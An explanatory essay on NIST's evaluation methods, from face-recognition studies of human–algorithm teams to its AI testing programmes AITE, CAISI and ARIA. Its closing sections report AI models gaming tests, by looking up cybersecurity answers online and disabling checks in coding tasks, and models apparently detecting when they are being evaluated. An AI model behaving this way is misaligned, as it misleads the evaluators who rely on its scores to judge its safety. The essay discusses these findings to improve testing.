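Neither cut-off is safe to copy. Someone with an AUC of 0.80 would work with the machine under the second cut-off but not the first. An agency would have to test its own staff and system, choose a cut-off from those results, and check it on new pairs. It would also need a good estimate of each person's accuracy, which requires more than 20 pairs.

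### People who can overrule the machine

Many organisations instead show an officer the machine's answer and let the officer decide. Experiments on this arrangement give much less encouraging results.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people match faces, first alone and then with the answers of a simulated system. They told participants that the system was right 95% of the time. Its help raised accuracy from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the 95% that participants would have scored by accepting every answer. Carragher and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, in which help from a system that was 97.6% accurate raised people's accuracy from 75.8% to only 85.0%.

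*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found a larger shortfall. Its 129 participants scored 65.3% alone and 78.9% with help from a system that was 92.3% accurate. They rejected many of the system's correct answers, and some who had been right changed their answers to match the system when it was wrong.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested people assisted by an algorithm that made no errors on the 160 face pairs, yet no participant reached 100% accuracy. Only a tenth of the pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare in real life. Participants who saw only the algorithm's "match" or "mismatch" decision became more inclined to answer "match", which could let impostors through at a border. Those who saw its similarity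 score were less biased, though no more accurate overall.

Fusion uses a fixed formula to combine the machine's answer with a rating the person gave without seeing it, so a hesitant "different" from the person cannot cancel a confident "same" from the machine. In human review, the person combines the two and can overrule the machine, but has to guess when it is wrong. Having people answer first does not solve this problem. Participants in the experiments by Hua and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues judged each pair alone before they saw the machine's answer, so the loss came when they combined the two answers.

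The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though. The fusion studies used AUC, which needs no threshold, while the review studies mainly counted correct decisions. The fusion results also came from averaging previously recorded ratings, not from officers at work. Most participants in the review studies were untrained members of the public, who may use a machine less well than forensic examiners would.

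Changing when people see the advice has not helped much so far. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people could choose when to see the machine's answer. They asked for it on 26.5% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was no different from when they always saw it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests sending people only the cases where the machine's score is close to its threshold. That would at least keep people from overturning the machine's most certain answers.

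Human review may still be worthwhile if its main purpose is to catch false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people judged pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, without being told the algorithms' answers. The reviewers caught more than 90% of these errors at the loosest security setting and about 80% at the strictest, where the faces looked more alike. At the strictest setting, their miss rate also varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy. A buyer who plans to use human reviewers could therefore choose between equally accurate algorithms by testing which one's mistakes people catch most often.

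A stricter setting is still safer overall, because it cuts the machine's false matches by a factor of ten or more, while the share of false matches that reviewers miss only about doubles.

However, the same reviewers failed to accept a third of the genuine matches. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the genuine pairs with the lowest scores and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Even a low rate matters because genuine matches vastly outnumber false ones at most checkpoints. If one match in 1,000 is false and reviewers reject even 3% of the genuine ones, they will stop about 30 honest people for each impostor they have a chance to catch.

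## How the approach carried over to NIST's work on AI

Phillips's most direct contribution to NIST's work on AI in general is a report about explanations. Some AI systems give reasons for their answers, as when a program that rejects a loan application lists the deciding factors. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) released *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* as a draft in August 2020. After a workshop and a public comment period, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) published the final version, which sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

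- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

A system can give a wrong explanation for a correct answer. A face recognition program might correctly match two pictures and highlight the eyes as the reason when its score depended mostly on the chin. The second and third principles can also conflict, because a complete account of a system may be too technical for most people, and a simple one leaves out a lot.

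The fourth principle resembles the harder kind of face identification, in which the system must first decide whether the face is in its database. In an example from Phillips and his co-authors, a bird classifier shown a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird instead of naming the nearest species.

### Judging people by the same principles

Phillips and colleagues then applied the four principles to people by reviewing psychological research on how people explain their own decisions. They noted that some experts want machines to do much better than people while others would settle for equal performance, and argued that a human baseline is useful either way.

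People readily give reasons for their decisions, but having to do so can make those decisions worse. They are usually bad at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but can do better when researchers infer their judgment from an indirect task. Their explanations may also confuse the audience. Research on juries found that most types of explanation given by forensic scientists were misleading or easy to misunderstand.

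People's explanations are often inaccurate too. In "choice blindness" experiments, participants misremember what they chose and then give reasons for a choice they never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to identify someone. A forensic examiner could therefore match two faces correctly but explain incorrectly to the court how they did it.

People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They are poor at estimating their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is correct. Fusion benefits because averaging gives a confident rating more influence than a hesitant one.

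Phillips and colleagues concluded that people meet the principles only to a limited extent, and that this provides a benchmark for AI systems. This benchmark is much weaker than those in the face recognition experiments. In the 2018 study, people and algorithms judged the same 20 pairs, so their AUCs could be compared directly. The review of explanations has no common task and gives no human score to compare with an AI system's.

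### Principles without a test

Phillips and colleagues reviewed methods that other researchers had developed, and their report contains no new test or metric for AI systems. Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by showing it to people and asking them to predict the system's output on a new input. One study of this kind found that people could predict a model better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the extra detail overwhelmed them.

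Researchers can check an explanation's accuracy by deleting the parts of a picture that the explanation marks as important and running the system again. If the system relied on those parts, its score should fall.

The review covers no methods for testing knowledge limits, because Phillips and colleagues found little work on them. The error rates used in face recognition would adapt well to such tests. A tester could count how often the bird classifier names a species when shown something else, and how often it refuses a clear picture of a bird. Raising the confidence the classifier needs before answering would reduce the first error and increase the second. Phillips and colleagues do not propose such a test in the report, though they hoped its principles would serve as "a roadmap for future measurement and evaluation activities".

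### NIST's tests of AI systems

Three later NIST programmes test AI systems. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on scientific and public safety tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates leading language models. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) studies what happens when people use AI applications.

| | AITE | CAISI's evaluations | ARIA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
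| Unseen data | All test data withheld | Some benchmarks withheld | Testers write many prompts during the test |
| Published results | Scores for named models | Scores for named models | Example scores for unnamed applications |
| Human baseline | None listed | Models compared with one another | People act as testers and judges |

AITE is the closest match to the four rules that Phillips and colleagues set out for government-run tests. NIST launched it in July 2026 as a neutral third party (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, and NIST runs the submitted models on them. It plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's scores and their uncertainty.

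NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, each with a published plan. One has 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 on checking variations in human genome data, and the third has 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images.

NIST opened the programme with results from only one example model, which is not enough to show whether the tests are too easy or too hard. Human scores would be useful because experts still tune quantum dots largely by intuition and trial and error. Without a human baseline, a buyer cannot tell whether a model is good enough to take over the work. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar results on other data and tasks.

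CAISI's evaluations show why independent tests are still needed. In May 2026 NIST published the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model, on nine benchmarks, two of them withheld from developers. DeepSeek had reported results roughly level with those of American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found the model was about eight months behind.

The scores on two of the software benchmarks were:

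| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's 30-point drop doesn't prove that it had trained on the public questions, because PortBench may simply be harder. GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points, and the two benchmarks use different tasks. PortBench does separate the models better. Their scores span 37 points on PortBench and only eight on the public benchmark, which looks like the three bears problem again.

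A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai rated the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had built and considered uncontaminated.

CAISI has not always followed the rule about publishing methods. When it released the DeepSeek results, it had not yet published a detailed description of PortBench. The other withheld benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, was only "semi-private", so some third parties might already have seen the puzzles.

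CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its NIST page. NIST says the centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "SI-driven uplift". Uplift usually means how much an AI system improves people's performance. Measuring it requires testing people with and without the system, so this work could bring human measurement back into the centre's evaluations.

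### The ARIA pilot

ARIA differs more from the face recognition tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without revealing later episodes.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used scripted prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it normally. Both groups wrote their own prompts, so developers could not have seen them in advance.

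NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The last two are averages of a score from trained annotators and one from the testers themselves. Its overall score was 6.30, and all three published examples fit the same formula:

overall risk = highest of the three levels' scores

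With this formula, an application cannot make up for a bad result at one level with good results at the others. NIST warned against comparing the three examples, because each was a different application doing a different task. A buyer would learn less from them than from an FRVT report, which gave several companies' results on the same pictures.

The pilot is finished, and in September 2026 NIST listed a manual for planning similar evaluations.

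### Guidance for other people's tests

Much of NIST's work on AI evaluation is advice to organisations that run their own tests. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide whose "Measure" function covers assessing risks. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (2024), Schwartz, Waters and colleagues at NIST expected ARIA's methods to help organisations carry out this function.

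The Framework also calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In 2025 NIST released an outline for a TEVV standard, intended to fit with international standards on AI testing, and invited comments until 12 September. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

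CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to testing language models in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The guide's intended readers include developers and outside evaluators. Guidance can reach far more systems than NIST could test itself, but it does not make a test independent, because a developer can follow good advice on choosing benchmarks and reporting results while still evaluating its own model.

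The draft also covers only automated benchmarks, which CAISI acknowledged cannot meet every evaluation goal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is not enough and asks for reliability to be an evaluation objective too. An AI agent that completes a task on one attempt and fails on the next may have a good average score and still be unsuitable for unsupervised work.

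In a February 2026 publication on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST also distinguished a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on similar questions, and analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. FRVT 2002 had dealt with a similar problem by running the same systems on twelve galleries of different people. In both cases, a single score gives little indication of how much the result would change with a new sample.

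### Phillips's influence or NIST's tradition?

NIST's biometric work and its later work on AI shared staff. Mark Przybocki co-wrote the 2000 article on biometric testing, both versions of the Four Principles and the ARIA planning manual. He also spoke for ARIA as chief of NIST's Information Access Division, saying in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single performance number is "often insufficient". Kristen Greene co-wrote the final Four Principles and several ARIA documents, including the pilot report.

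Phillips is not an author of the ARIA pilot plan, design document, pilot report or planning manual. The pilot report cites seven works, none by him or about face recognition.

ARIA's three levels loosely resemble the three levels of test in the 2000 article. Model testing is similar to a technology evaluation. Field testing is similar to a scenario evaluation, because recruited people use the application in a simulated setting. Red teaming has no counterpart in the article, and ARIA has no operational evaluation at a real site. Przybocki's involvement makes some influence plausible, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of it, because engineers commonly move from controlled tests towards realistic use.

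NIST's own tradition of evaluation may explain its approach to AI as much as Phillips's work does. NIST (2024) traces ARIA to decades of evaluations in biometrics, multimedia and information retrieval (searching collections of documents). These evaluations gave participants common tasks, data and metrics. NIST was also testing speaker recognition by 2000, so someone there could have learned to run independent tests without working on faces. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* likewise describes AITE as the latest in its laboratory's portfolio of evaluations.

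Comparing systems with people is a central part of Phillips's work, but NIST's 2024 description of its usual method does not mention it. The Four Principles, on which he was first author, includes such a comparison, but the published descriptions of the three later testing programmes do not. This suggests that those programmes draw more on NIST's general tradition than on Phillips's work in particular, although his face recognition tests had been part of that tradition for more than two decades.

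### Where the method fits less well

In Phillips's tests, the testers know whether two photographs show the same person. It can be much harder to determine whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) wrote in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that because language models have many uses, tests based on "ground truth" are irrelevant for measuring their accuracy and unable to assess harms.

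The claim about accuracy is too broad, since a mathematics problem has the same right answer whoever asks it. The claim about harms has better support. In one set of 741 judgments from the ARIA pilot about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators could not tell in 111 cases (15%). A separate set of 267 judgments, which NIST calls calibrated, contained only yes and no answers, so careful preparation may remove some of the doubt.

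Schwartz, Waters and colleagues argued that a system can perform its task well and still cause harm, so an accuracy score cannot replace a measure of risk. ARIA therefore includes the people who use the system and asks field testers, for example, how likely they are to prepare the recommended meal or take the recommended trip.

NIST also uses harmless substitutes for dangerous subjects. In the television test, later episodes stand in for information that could help someone do harm, such as details about dangerous biological materials. The application must discuss everything up to a chosen episode and reveal nothing after it. This restores a fairly clear right answer and two kinds of error. Revealing a spoiler resembles a false accept, and withholding permitted information resembles a false reject.

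A model's success at withholding spoilers may not predict its success at withholding information about weapons. Developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, so a model could reveal television plots but withhold dangerous information about biology, or the reverse. To find out how well spoilers substitute for weapons information, NIST would have to test the same models on both subjects and compare the results.

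Keeping the questions secret is also harder than it was with face recognition. The companies in FRVT 2002 ran their systems under government supervision, whereas in the ARIA pilot NIST sent prompts to the applications online. A developer that hosts its own model can record these prompts, so a withheld question may stop being secret the first time NIST uses it.

Keeping test questions secret also does not prevent every kind of cheating. In CAISI's tests, NIST found models that looked up answers to cybersecurity challenges online and others that disabled checks in coding tasks. Unpublished questions make answers harder to look up, but a model can still exploit a flaw in the scoring of a test it has never seen.

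A language model may also detect that it is being tested, whereas a face recognition algorithm gives a pair of pictures the same score at NIST as at an airport. AI developers have reported signs that some of their language models can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use, even if the testers keep their questions secret. ARIA's field testing may reduce this problem, because ordinary requests look less like a test. To confirm that, evaluators would need to compare a model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use.
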